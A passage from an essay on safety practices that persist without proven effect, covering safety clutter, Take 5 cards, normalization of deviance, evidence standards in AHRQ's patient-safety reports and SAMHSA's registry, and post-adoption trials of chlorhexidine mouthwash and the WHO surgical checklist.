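This suggests that premise 3 is too narrow. Under that premise, useless practices survive because harm is rare or hard to trace, but the make-up of management can be observed at any time. Employers were already sending the government the figures they needed to evaluate their programmes, yet for decades hardly anyone used those figures to do so.

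### Safety work and safety clutter

In *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work*, Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, training, meetings and risk assessments, and the "safety of work" for how well people are protected from harm as they do their jobs. Some safety work acts directly on a hazard, such as installing a guard rail. Much of it instead expresses the organisation's values, satisfies outsiders or keeps an internal system running, so it can continue for years without making anyone safer.

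Safety work that people keep up for such reasons is a safety ritual, even if it is effective. Washing one's hands before touching a patient, for example, may both show care and prevent an infection. An organisation can test whether a practice is a ritual by asking what evidence would persuade it to stop, and if no evidence would, the practice is a ritual.

Safety rituals also accumulate. *Safety Clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) describes procedures, documents and roles that people in organisations maintain in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer, and attributes their build-up to duplication, generalisation and over-specification. For instance, a worker may record the same hazard on one form for the employer and another for the client. A rule for dangerous work may spread to an office where the danger does not exist. A procedure may prescribe each movement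 of a task that any competent worker can do safely in several ways.

Clutter persists because adding a safety measure is much easier than removing one. After an accident, a manager who introduces a new form has visibly responded. A manager who later wants to abolish it must argue that nobody will be hurt as a result, and will look reckless if an accident follows for any reason. Rae and colleagues add that removing even a useless activity makes people less certain that they are safe. Removing a safety practice may therefore require more evidence than adopting it did. This partly answers Powell's complaint that institutional theory doesn't explain how practices lose their influence.

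*Safety Clutter* explains how clutter accumulates better than it measures how much there is. It does not show that most safety paperwork is clutter, or that workers can always tell which procedures are useless. A form that seems pointless may exist because of an accident that happened before the current staff arrived.

### The Take 5 card

The "Take 5" card is much like the forklift card in the warehouse example. Before starting a task, a worker stops for a few minutes, thinks about what could go wrong, and writes the hazards and precautions on a small card. Many companies in construction and mining require it.

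In *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022), Jop Havinga, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire and Drew Rae studied the practice at a major infrastructure construction project. The project alternated between periods when the cards were mandatory, optional, or banned by management. They interviewed workers and observed them at work in each period. They also listed the ways a card might plausibly prevent an accident and looked for evidence of each, both at the project and in other field studies.

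The researchers found no evidence that the cards improved work planning, made workers more careful during a task, taught them about hazards or helped the organisation learn about and manage hazards. Some workers did believe in the cards, but thought they helped somebody else, perhaps a less experienced colleague, or would help on some other occasion. The researchers call this the "Not for Me" effect.

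Havinga and colleagues concluded that companies probably keep the cards for other reasons. A completed card leaves a record that may ease anxiety now and deflect blame later, and it lets both the worker and the company look diligent. This matches the definition of a safety ritual and resembles Meyer and Rowan's account of the No Smoking sign.

The study does not prove that Take 5 cards have no effect on injuries. Serious injuries are too rare for a trial at one project to detect a moderate change in them, and the researchers instead examined the steps by which the cards were supposed to work. They could have missed a small effect, or one that appears only at sites with poor planning. The cards therefore do not yet meet the strict definition of an ineffective practice used here. But if a card does not change how anyone plans or performs a task, it is hard to see how it could prevent an accident.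 Examining these steps is also a practical way to assess a measure meant to prevent a harm that is too rare to count.

### How a ritual can do harm

The most obvious objection to a safety measure that does not affect the danger is the time it takes. If 500 workers each spend five minutes on a card twice a day for 220 working days, they use more than 18,000 hours a year, about the working time of ten full-time employees. That may be a reasonable use of time if it prevents a death, but not if it only produces tidy records.

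Rituals can also crowd out better measures. Safety staff who spend the week collecting and checking cards have less time to inspect the machinery. This is an example of the diverted resources that Bromley and Powell warn about. Wijen points out that fixed practices also leave people less room to invent better ones. Rae and colleagues argue that clutter makes workers cynical about safety rules. If so, a useless rule may weaken useful ones, because a worker who has learned to sign one form without reading it may well do the same with the next. Staff can treat a surgical checklist as a tick-box exercise in this way, whatever its value when they use it properly.

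False assurance may be the most serious harm. Suppose a site has 100 accidents a year, and its managers are considering barriers that would prevent 25 of them. If they reject the barriers because they believe the site's cards have already dealt with most of the risk, the site will have 100 accidents a year instead of 75, even though the cards have no effect on any task. False assurance can also mislead outsiders. King and Lenox warned that an industry code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful, so that customers and campaigners no longer know whom to press for improvements.

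*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still produce a catastrophe. Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to accept a departure from safety norms because nothing bad has happened yet. Once they have redefined the departure as normal, it no longer breaks any rule, so full compliance can precede a disaster.

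The paper's clearest example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had openly documented damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers argued in a teleconference that the cold could make the seals fail. By then, those who urged caution had to prove that a launch would be unsafe, and NASA's administrators overruled them. The paper finds a similar pattern in the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more and more authority while letting it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed and judged acceptable.

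A third case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, fits the argument less well because it involved a policy–practice gap. Operators there habitually handled faults through informal workarounds, and their practice had drifted far from the written procedures, so closer compliance might have helped.

All three cases were also well-documented failures to begin with. The paper acknowledges that they illustrate how such drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. It does not cover organisations that followed similar procedures without an accident. The cases are good evidence that completing a process does not prove a system is safe, but they do not show that the processes were worthless. At NASA, for example, the engineers' warning reached the administrators through a formal channel, and the launch went ahead because the administrators had the power to dismiss it.

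### Whether empty forms can become real

Defenders of ceremonial adoption reply that it can be a first step. In *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett (2010) uses the term recoupling for the process by which a policy and the work it is supposed to govern, once loosely connected, become tightly linked. Hallett spent two years observing an American elementary school where teachers had long enjoyed considerable freedom, regardless of the official accountability rules. A new principal began to enforce the rules, which put the policy into practice, but the teachers found this deeply distressing and the school fell into conflict.

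Hallett's study shows that a policy–practice gap can close, though it covers one school and did not set out to measure whether children learned more. Recoupling does not by itself close a means–ends gap. If the policy is useless, enforcing it makes people spend more time and effort on a ritual.

Research on equal opportunity is more encouraging. Kalev and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Edelman and Petterson, which found that equal opportunity departments did not make workforces more diverse on their own, but did expand recruitment programmes that increased diversity. A company that set up such a department mainly to satisfy the law could therefore have ended up with people who had the time and motive to do something useful. Training may also help. Wijen quotes an earlier version of Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review, which reported that decoupling became infrequent where companies had already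 used training to build an ethics code into daily activities.

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made the related argument that a company which announces ideals it does not yet meet may be moved to improve, partly because others can hold it to its words. Critics who punish every gap between talk and action could discourage companies from announcing any ideals. The argument is theoretical and depends on somebody noticing the gap and caring about it.

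The Responsible Care programme eventually added outside verification, which it had lacked when King and Lenox studied it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King reports that a federal government report credited their research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. He also observes that effective self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. On this account, Responsible Care improved partly because outsiders measured and published the results, not simply because members kept repeating their commitments.

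It is less clear how much the reformed programme achieves. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party checks at nearly 1,200 member facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it does not compare members with similar companies outside the programme. That comparison matters because members in the 1990s could have reported much larger reductions while improving no faster than other companies.

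A different defence is that rituals keep people's attention on safety even when the particular steps achieve little. Meyer and Rowan thought that displays of confidence could commit people to acting in good faith and doing their best, and a daily safety routine might do the same for a work crew. The Take 5 study is the most direct test of this idea described here, and it is evidence against the idea, since the researchers found no sign that the cards made workers more attentive. The diversity study gives the idea some support, because training had better effects where someone was also responsible for progress. A ritual may therefore support a measure that works. Managers who keep a ritual for this reason can check whether it helps by comparing how people work with and without it.

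## How much evidence a practice needs before it is listed

Premise 2 is that a repository makes copying easier and lends authority to what it lists. The authority a listing deserves depends on the evidence its compilers required. If they accept anything that sounds sensible, organisations will copy some useless measures with more confidence than before, but requiring a large trial every time will delay useful measures for years and keep some out altogether.

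Compilers usually discuss the evidence a practice needs in terms of its strength, a grade for how confident one can be that the practice has the stated effect. This is different from the size of the effect, since a few poor studies can suggest a huge benefit. A single grade can also hide differences in the strength of evidence for a practice's separate effects. Bass and colleagues found moderate evidence that software which checks doctors' prescriptions reduces medication errors, but only low-strength evidence that it prevents the injuries drugs cause.

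Two American repositories had to write down their standards for what to list: AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer* series and a national registry of mental health and addiction programmes, whose suspension became public in January 2018.

### The first report and its admission rule

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it called for a list of best practices for all clinicians. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) asked the National Quality Forum, a public-private partnership, to draw up the list. AHRQ also commissioned researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University to review the evidence. According to AHRQ's *Chapter 1. An Introduction to the Report*, 40 authors reviewed more than 3,000 pieces of literature in under six months. Shojania, Duncan and McDonald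 (2001) published the findings in *Making Health Care Safer*. The National Quality Forum and the Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals, later used them in their own rankings, so a judgement made for one list could influence several others.

According to its abstract, *Making health care safer* accepted only studies that measured illness or death, or something clearly linked to them, for most practices. A study that only counted completed checklists would not have qualified. The report relaxed this rule for some practices from outside health care.

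AHRQ made other exceptions too. It reviewed bar codes for identifying patients, despite the thin evidence, because they were so well known that readers would expect to find them. It left out some practices whose value seemed self-evident, such as removing from the wards concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill a patient who receives it by mistake. But it warned that even an obvious precaution can go wrong. Some surgeons mark the part of the body they intend to operate on, while others mark the part to avoid, so a mark can lead to surgery on the wrong part.

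The report covered 79 practices, and four editors scored nearly all of them from 0 to 10. According to AHRQ's summary, the editors imagined leading a large health organisation that wanted to improve safety within three years and did not have to worry much about resources. The 11 highest-rated practices were mostly clinical, such as giving surgical patients antibiotics and using ultrasound to guide a tube into a large vein. Computerised systems for ordering drugs were in the middle of five groups, and bar codes and aviation-style team training were in the group below. Checklists before anaesthesia and counts of surgical sponges were in the lowest group.

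*Chapter 57. Practices Rated by Strength of Evidence* explains that a practice could score low either because hardly anyone had evaluated it or because rigorous studies had found its effect negligible. The editors also scored how much each practice deserved further research. An untested practice could do well on that scale but an ineffective one would not, so anyone who copied only the main ranking could no longer tell them apart.

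### The 2002 debate over trials

The low ratings for popular practices drew criticism from leaders of the patient safety movement. Leape, Berwick and Bates (2002), in *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety*, called the report "superb and groundbreaking" but objected to its standard of evidence. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can test a drug or a catheter in a trial much more easily than a reorganisation of a hospital or a defence against a rare accident.
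2. Aviation and other industries became very safe without such trials, by making many sensible changes.
3. A ranking that favours trials will therefore place narrow clinical measures above broader ones that may prevent more harm.
4. Patients suffer avoidable injuries while hospitals wait for proof.

On this view, compilers should also accept practical experience, including experience from other industries, and expert judgement.

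AHRQ conceded in its 2001 report that for accidents as uncommon as surgery on the wrong part of the body, it is "all but impossible" to show statistically that a precaution works. If such an accident happened once in 100,000 operations, a trial would need about five million operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a measure that halved the risk.

*Chapter 2. Drawing on Safety Practices from Outside Healthcare* points out that aviation and anaesthesia have excellent safety records, but researchers struggle to tell which practices produced them. Deaths and major complications from anaesthesia had become too rare to measure even in large studies across several hospitals. Yet researchers had little evidence that routine monitoring of patients during operations, the most plausible cause, explained the improvement. A hospital that borrows a single practice from a safe industry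 may therefore pick one that made no difference there. Hospitals had already adopted total quality management because it was presumed to have worked elsewhere, and evaluations had found little evidence that it worked in health care.

The third step describes the 2001 ranking well, though research money probably mattered as much as the preference for trials. In *Trends in adverse events over time*, Shojania and Thomas put the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds most of the US government's medical research, at roughly 60 times AHRQ's. Stronger evidence could accumulate for clinical measures partly because far more people had the money to study them.

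Shojania and colleagues replied that relying on good sense also has drawbacks, because plausible measures often fail. The 2001 report cited drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats and hormone replacement to prevent deaths from heart disease. Doctors had believed in both until good studies found that they did not help or even did harm. Many hospitals also discouraged doctors from giving drug orders aloud, on the theory that this causes mistakes, but the only close study the reviewers found reported fewer errors in spoken orders than in written ones.

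Shojania and colleagues wanted good evidence especially for practices that are expensive, complicated or risky, because an ineffective measure can displace a better one. They did not require a trial for simple measures such as locking away potassium chloride.

In 2007, Andrew Auerbach, Seth Landefeld and Kaveh Shojania disputed the claim that patient safety is too urgent to wait for evidence, according to UCSF's *Evidence of results is key to improving healthcare* (2007). They pointed out that cancer, AIDS and heart disease are also urgent, yet doctors still expect proof before they recommend a new treatment for those diseases to large numbers of patients.

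Auerbach and colleagues also discussed hand washing, which is often cited as a measure too obvious to need testing. Clean hands reduce the spread of infection, but a hospital still needs a way to get staff to wash them, such as a poster campaign, a training course or a new kind of dispenser. The researchers noted that many hospitals had tried such strategies without establishing that staff washed their hands more often. A repository can therefore list a sound goal alongside a useless way of reaching it. Where a randomised trial is impossible, the researchers wanted other forms of evaluation, which they thought could also give robust answers.

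Much of the disagreement disappears once we count what a hospital must give up to adopt a practice. Suppose a new measure would prevent 20 injuries a year if it works and do nothing if it doesn't. If a hospital has to drop a proven measure that prevents one injury a year to make room for it, the new measure is worth adopting as long as it has more than a 5% chance of working. If the dropped measure prevents 12 injuries a year, that chance must exceed 60%. Expert judgement may be enough to justify the first swap, but the second calls for data. If the new measure could also cause injuries, it needs a higher chance of working in both cases.

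By this reasoning, a repository should require more evidence for more expensive practices. The 2001 editors recorded how costly and complex each practice was but deliberately left this out of the score. Their ranking could therefore place cheap precautions too low and expensive ones too high.

One celebrated safety project combined the two approaches. Staff in 103 American intensive care units followed a set of clinical steps, each supported by research, to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters. They used a checklist and lessons about teamwork from outside medicine to help them carry out the steps. Shojania and Thomas report that infections fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. But the project had no control group and lost about 40% of its potential data. In a later study that tried to replicate it, units without the programme improved about as much as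 units with it. The clinical steps may still have worked, because the comparison units could have been adopting them at the same time, but it is much less clear that the programme added anything.

### How the series grades practices now

The second report, AHRQ's *Making Health Care Safer II* (2013), accepted that trials are often impossible for rare events and large organisational changes, and it broadened its measure of the strength of evidence. Besides study results, its reviewers considered whether anyone had explained why a practice should work, how hospitals had implemented it, and what kind of hospital it had worked in. An explanation of why a practice should work gives a plausible but untested practice a better chance of being listed. It also gives later researchers specific steps to check, as Havinga and colleagues did with the Take 5 cards.

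The 2013 team started with 158 candidates, reviewed 41 and encouraged 22, ten of them strongly. Its reviewers judged the evidence of effectiveness to be at least moderate for only 20 of the 41, so at least two of the encouraged practices had weaker evidence. The strongly encouraged practices included checklists before anaesthesia, which had been in the lowest group in 2001.

Some practices on this list spread further than others. The panel encouraged both team training and medication reconciliation, in which staff check a patient's full list of medicines when a new team takes over care. In the same year, Shojania and Thomas wrote that an intensive form of team training had substantially reduced deaths after surgery but had not spread widely. It required hospitals to prepare for months and close operating rooms. Medication reconciliation had spread widely despite limited evidence. Convenience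 may have mattered more than strength of evidence, though other pressures, such as accreditation, could also explain the difference.

For the fourth report, ECRI's *Advancing Evidence-Based Patient Safety* describes how a panel of experts cut 326 candidate practices to 26 priority topics. Researchers reviewed 13 topics in the first round, using faster and less thorough methods than a full systematic review. The panel's 15 members included clinicians, officials, researchers and a representative of patients. They received the reviews and recorded their own opinions on a form, though two had not done so before the panel met. They then discussed the results online in January 2024 and voted individually on this scale:

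| Rating | What the panel member believes | Advice to hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly encouraged | Would certainly choose a hospital that uses the practice for a loved one | Most should use it |
| Encouraged | Would choose such a hospital, but has doubts about the effect, the cost or the difficulty | Many should use it, if they have the capacity |
| Discouraged | Harms and costs may outweigh the benefit | The evidence does not justify it |
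| Strongly discouraged | The evidence indicates that the practice is harmful or ineffective | No cost is justified |

Members could also decline to rate a practice, and they could stay neutral in the final vote. Asking for opinions before the discussion reduces the risk of an informational cascade, because members commit themselves before they hear what respected colleagues think. The final vote has less of this protection because it comes after the discussion.

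Panel members rated each practice on the strength of its evidence, but also on how serious the problem was, whether the practice made sense, what harm it might do, how hard it was to introduce and what they had seen in their own careers. The panel could therefore encourage a practice with weak evidence. For example, it encouraged rapid response teams even though the strength of evidence that they save lives was low.

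In the first round, Bass and colleagues classed eight practices as encouraged, two as discouraged and three as neutral, and recorded mixed advice on two. One discouraged practice was using tools that predict or recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The previous report had found moderate evidence that automated versions improved care and patient outcomes, but newer studies of adults found no effect on deaths or time in hospital, and staff complained of too many alerts and poor accuracy. The panel discouraged these tools because they lacked evidence of benefit and took many resources to run.

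The other discouraged practice was training health workers to recognise their implicit biases. The reviewers found no study that measured patient safety directly, so they drew no conclusion about whether the training improved safety. In the detailed results, the panel "did not encourage" the training for this purpose but acknowledged that it mattered for others. Yet the summary table lists it under "Discouraged", next to the sepsis tools. A hospital manager who reads only the table cannot tell that the training had not been tested for its effect on safety, whereas the sepsis tools had repeatedly failed to help adult patients. The panel was mostly neutral about structured conversations with families when patients leave hospital, although evidence for that practice was similarly lacking.

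A favourable label can also mislead. The table lists preventing the spread of drug-resistant infections as "Encouraged", although the panel was reluctant to recommend any specific way of doing it. All but one member encouraged surgical report cards, which tell hospitals how their results compare with others'. Hospitals that used the cards to start an improvement programme often saw better results afterwards, but better-controlled studies mostly found no statistically significant benefit. The panel explained that report cards help only when they lead to improvements suited to the particular hospital, but somebody copying the rating can easily leave that condition out.

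New York State Dental Association's *EHC Issues Report on Patient Safety Practices* (2025) includes the official notice of a second round of voting, for 2024–2025. Members could again vote neutral, and they could now also answer that a practice had too little evidence to rate, a small change that gives untested practices their own label.

### The national registry of programmes

The National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices covered treatment and prevention programmes for addiction, depression and family problems, among other problems. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US government agency, began it in 1997 as a ranking of drug prevention programmes that experts recognised, and later changed the registry's rules twice.

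Under the 2007 rules, the research behind a programme had to meet minimum standards of method but did not have to include a randomised trial. Four experts reviewed each programme and gave separate numerical scores for the quality of the research and the programme's readiness for use elsewhere. Each entry also noted adverse effects and attempts at replication. The registry gave no overall verdict because its designers wanted clinics to decide which programme suited their patients.

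Developers could nominate their own programmes to the registry, as they can at nearly half of comparable registries. Irregular funding made the registry depend on these nominations in its early years, and it filled with commercial prevention programmes. Relying on nominations influences which programmes spread even if every review is fair, because a good programme that nobody sells may have nobody to nominate it.

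Developers may also pick the most favourable study. Suppose ten teams test a useless programme, and each has a 2.5% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one team finds a benefit is about 22%. If each team measures five unrelated outcomes, that chance rises to about 72%. A registry that admits programmes after one favourable result will let in many useless ones unless its reviewers look for studies that found no benefit.

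In late 2015 SAMHSA replaced the separate scores with a rating of effective, promising or ineffective for each outcome. Registry staff now chose the literature for review, which should have made it harder for developers to submit only favorable studies, and entries reported a standard measure of effect size. But SAMHSA also dropped the minimum standards of method, cut the number of reviewers to one or two, and removed information on adverse effects and replications. Because weak studies could now qualify, it had to add an "inconclusive" category.

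The new reviews drew on less evidence. For 110 programmes that went through both systems, the average number of studies and reports behind the quality assessment fell from three to two. Reviewers relied entirely on material from outside scientific journals in 18% of the new reviews, up from 12% of the old ones. About 6% of outcomes in the new entries carried a warning not to trust the size of the effect because the study was weak, but 78% of those were still rated "promising". These counts come from a defender of the registry with family ties to the developer of its 2007 version, so they are not independent.

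Some developers whose programmes were rated "inconclusive" still advertised them as listed on the registry. This fits premise 2 well, because the listing impressed customers, or the developers expected it to, even when the rating did not support the programme. Journalists could also miss the difference between being listed and being shown to work. Scientific American's *Trump Administration Halts Program That Evaluates Substance Abuse and Behavioral Health Therapies* described all 453 programmes on the registry's website as shown to be effective by rigorous measures. A physician in the article called the registry "a gold seal of approval". But authority alone does not make a practice spread. The same physician reported that only 3% of children with behavioural and emotional problems received evidence-based services, partly because good programmes are often expensive.

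SAMHSA ended the contract for running the registry in December 2017, and the decision became public the following month. Elinore McCance-Katz, who headed the agency, argued that reviews regularly depended on a single study from outside the scientific journals. She also complained that she found no medication-based treatments for opioid addiction and very few programmes for schizophrenia.

The complaint about coverage was largely mistaken. Of the 479 programmes the registry had reviewed, 26 dealt with opioid misuse, including 16 that used medication, and 35 dealt with serious mental illness. The complaint about rigour was fairer, but it applied mainly to the 2015 rules. About a quarter of the programmes (123) had been reviewed only under those rules, and the other 356 had a review under the stricter 2007 rules. Even so, an average of three sources per programme is not much, and a review under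 stricter rules does not prove that a programme works.

The replacement was not obviously stricter. In April 2018 SAMHSA's new online resource centre offered 138 items, nearly half of which were guidelines or statements of expert consensus. Of its 44 mental health resources, 11 were the agency's own web pages, which described treatments as evidence-based without giving any references.

### How practices leave a list

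SAMHSA stopped work on everything, though it could have reviewed the 123 doubtful entries again and kept the rest. At first it left the website up, so visitors could still consult entries that developers could no longer update. A frozen list like this continues to lend authority to its entries after the compilers have stopped checking them.

One of the 11 top-rated practices in the 2001 *Making Healthcare Safer* report, by Shojania and colleagues, was giving certain surgical patients beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, to prevent heart problems during and after an operation. AHRQ now warns on its patient safety website that reviews like the 2001 report go out of date. Beta-blockers are not among the 22 practices that the panel encouraged in 2013, but that list contained only encouragements, so a hospital that had followed the 2001 ranking could not tell from it whether to stop. The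 newer scale includes two levels of discouragement, which can give such a hospital a clear reason to de-adopt a practice, meaning to withdraw it deliberately.

A rating can only do this if somebody revisits the practice. The third report, in 2020, made no recommendations about which practices hospitals should adopt, and the first round of the fourth re-examined only a few practices from the 2013 list. That list strongly encouraged a bundle of measures against pneumonia in patients on ventilators, including cleaning their mouths with the antiseptic chlorhexidine. The 2023–2024 panel did not rate the bundle again, so the 2013 recommendation remained the series' most recent one.

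## Hospital safety measures tested after they had spread

The 2013 *Making Healthcare Safer* list strongly encouraged American hospitals to use surgical checklists and to clean ventilated patients' mouths with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic mouthwash. It also encouraged rapid response teams, which treat patients on ordinary wards who suddenly get worse. Researchers ran some of the most informative tests of the checklist and the mouthwash when both were already in wide use. Rapid response teams spread through American hospitals just after a large trial had found no benefit.

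### Chlorhexidine mouthwash for ventilated patients

A ventilator pumps air through a tube in the patient's windpipe. Bacteria from the mouth can slip past the tube into the lungs and cause pneumonia, so rinsing the mouth with an antiseptic such as chlorhexidine seems sensible. Dale, Rose and colleagues (2021) describe how the practice spread in *Effect of oral chlorhexidine de-adoption and implementation of an oral care bundle*. Early meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, reported that chlorhexidine cut this pneumonia by 30–40%, and doctors believed that the pneumonia caused many deaths. The rinse was cheap and simple, and it was added to a bundle, a set of measures that staff apply together. In surveys, up to 70% of intensive care units in North America and Europe used it daily.

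Nobody had shown that the chlorhexidine mouth rinse saved lives. Two later meta-analyses suggested that it failed to prevent pneumonia and might increase deaths. One estimated that it raised the odds of dying by 25%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 50%. A possible explanation is that strong chlorhexidine damages the lining of the mouth and lets bacteria into the blood.

The early results may have misled doctors because pneumonia is hard to diagnose in a ventilated patient. The usual signs are subjective and other conditions can produce them, according to *Strategies to prevent ventilator-associated pneumonia, ventilator-associated events, and nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia*, a guideline for American hospitals (Klompas, Branson and colleagues, 2022). A rinse that removes bacteria from the mouth could make laboratory samples look cleaner, and so reduce diagnoses, without preventing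 any disease in the lungs. Ventilator pneumonia was common enough to count, but hospitals could not count it reliably. Many reported large falls over 20 years, yet an independent federal audit found a stable rate between 2005 and 2013.

Even if the rinse prevented pneumonia, it could not have saved many lives. By the guideline's figures, up to one in ten ventilated patients develops pneumonia, and roughly one in ten of those dies because of it. Preventing a third of the cases would save about three lives per 1,000 patients. In a unit where 21% of ventilated patients die, the suspected harm would mean about 30 extra deaths per 1,000 by the central estimate, or about eight at the low end. A doctor who thought the central estimate had even a one-in-ten chance of being right would have had reason to stop using the rinse.

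Dale and colleagues tested what happens when hospitals stop using chlorhexidine mouth rinse. Their trial, CHORAL, ran in six intensive care units in Toronto from December 2017 to January 2019. All six units began by using the rinse four times a day, then stopped one at a time, at two-month intervals, in random order. On each unit's stop date, pharmacists removed the rinse from its stock, and nurses switched to brushing patients' teeth twice a day and moistening their mouths and lips every four hours. The researchers offered this alternative because staff who believe in a treatment are reluctant to withhold it without a replacement.

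Of the patients treated before the switch, 21.2% died in intensive care, compared with 23.5% of those treated after it. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated that the odds of death were 1.13 times as high without chlorhexidine (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.54). Infection-related complications rose from 24 of 947 patients to 48 of 987, but there was no clear difference after adjustment, and the confidence interval was again very wide.

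The trial is weak evidence either way. It enrolled 3,260 of a planned 4,200 patients, and patients in the same unit resembled one another more than expected, which made the data less informative. If chlorhexidine raised the odds of death by 25%, removing it should have cut them to 0.80 of their previous level, which is just outside the interval. A smaller harm or a benefit is still possible. The Toronto units also used a 0.12% solution, while earlier studies used 1% or more, so the result may not apply to stronger rinses.

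The trial showed that a hospital can drop an established routine quickly. Observers saw staff use chlorhexidine in 61% of mouth-care sessions before the switch and in none afterwards. Toothbrushing rose from 37% of sessions to 73%.

In 2022, Klompas and colleagues listed chlorhexidine mouth care as "not recommended" and added daily toothbrushing to their essential practices. Of the other measures in the 2013 bundle, they recommended waking patients regularly or using protocols to limit sedation, and they reclassified breathing tubes that drain fluid from the throat as optional rather than essential. The 2013 panel had given the whole bundle one rating, so a hospital could not tell which parts deserved it. Dropping chlorhexidine was reasonable even without proof that it kills patients, because by then there was little reason to think it helped them.

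### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its surgical checklist in 2008. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Across these three pauses, it goes through 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the planned operation.

Haynes and colleagues published the first major test of the WHO surgical safety checklist in 2009. They compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 operations afterwards, in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

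Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks of the study. According to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*, a safety agency required every hospital in England and Wales to use the checklist by February 2010. The Canadian province of Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist, starting in July 2010. Within a few years, almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide were using the checklist or had expressed interest in it.

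The 2009 study had no control group, and surgery was becoming safer anyway. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024), a review of checklist research, includes a study from a hospital in Auckland where patients' results improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist. With such a trend, a before-and-after comparison could make almost any measure introduced during that period look effective.

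Ontario's policy allowed a much larger test. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations in the province's hospitals before they introduced a checklist with a similar number afterwards. They studied each hospital for three months ending three months before it introduced the checklist, and for another three months starting three months after. They found no significant fall in deaths or complications. If the checklist had cut deaths as much as it seemed to in the eight hospitals, about 400 patients would have died in the second period, rather than the roughly 690 implied by the adjusted death rate.

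But this was not evidence that the checklist did nothing. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% decrease to a 3% increase. If the checklist caused the observed fall in the death rate, from 0.71% to 0.65%, it would have saved 60 lives per 100,000 operations, which would be well worth a few minutes of a surgical team's time.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), reported a randomised trial with more favourable results. Five surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist one after another in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

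The Norwegian figure of 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which staff completed all three parts of the checklist. Another 820 operations after its introduction had part or all of it missing. Leaving these out made the checklist look only slightly better, with complications falling by 8.4 percentage points instead of the 7.5 found when the researchers counted every operation. The difference could have been larger, because teams may skip steps in the most difficult cases.

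Other weaknesses may matter more. The share of orthopaedic operations rose from 33% to 55% between the two stages, though the benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The surgeons and ward doctors who recorded complications knew whether their department had started using the checklist, although nobody had told them which outcomes the study would measure. With only five departments, a coincidental improvement in one or two could have changed the result considerably.

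*World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* (Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2016) matched 29,250 patients treated at one Chilean hospital before the checklist was introduced with similar patients treated afterwards. Deaths fell, but the researchers did not check how well staff had used the checklist.

| Study | Setting | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
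| Haynes and colleagues (2009) | Eight hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | Five departments, random order | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| Lacassie and colleagues | One hospital, matched patients | 0.82% to 0.65% | No overall figure |

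The complication rates are not directly comparable. The Ontario researchers used administrative records, which miss some complications, and about 60% of the operations they studied were on outpatients.

Counting the favourable studies doesn't settle the question either. Qaiser and colleagues found that deaths fell in 12 of the 13 studies they accepted, but this count gives Ontario's small, uncertain fall the same weight as a large one. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that such events did not fall consistently.

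### Whether the checklist failed or was only performed

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. If that figure was accurate, the disappointing result suggests a means–ends gap. It suggests a policy–practice gap if staff mostly just filled in forms, in which case the study is weak evidence of what the checklist could do. The surgeon Lucian Leape, who had argued in 2002 for accepting practical experience as evidence, doubted the figures in an editorial published with the study. The Hospitalist summarised his editorial under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

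Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, later saw how one large Canadian teaching hospital produced such figures. They watched 51 operations and interviewed nurses about recording compliance on an electronic form. The hospital had to tell Ontario's health ministry the percentage of operations in which teams used the checklist. The figure was linked to funding decisions, and nobody audited it.

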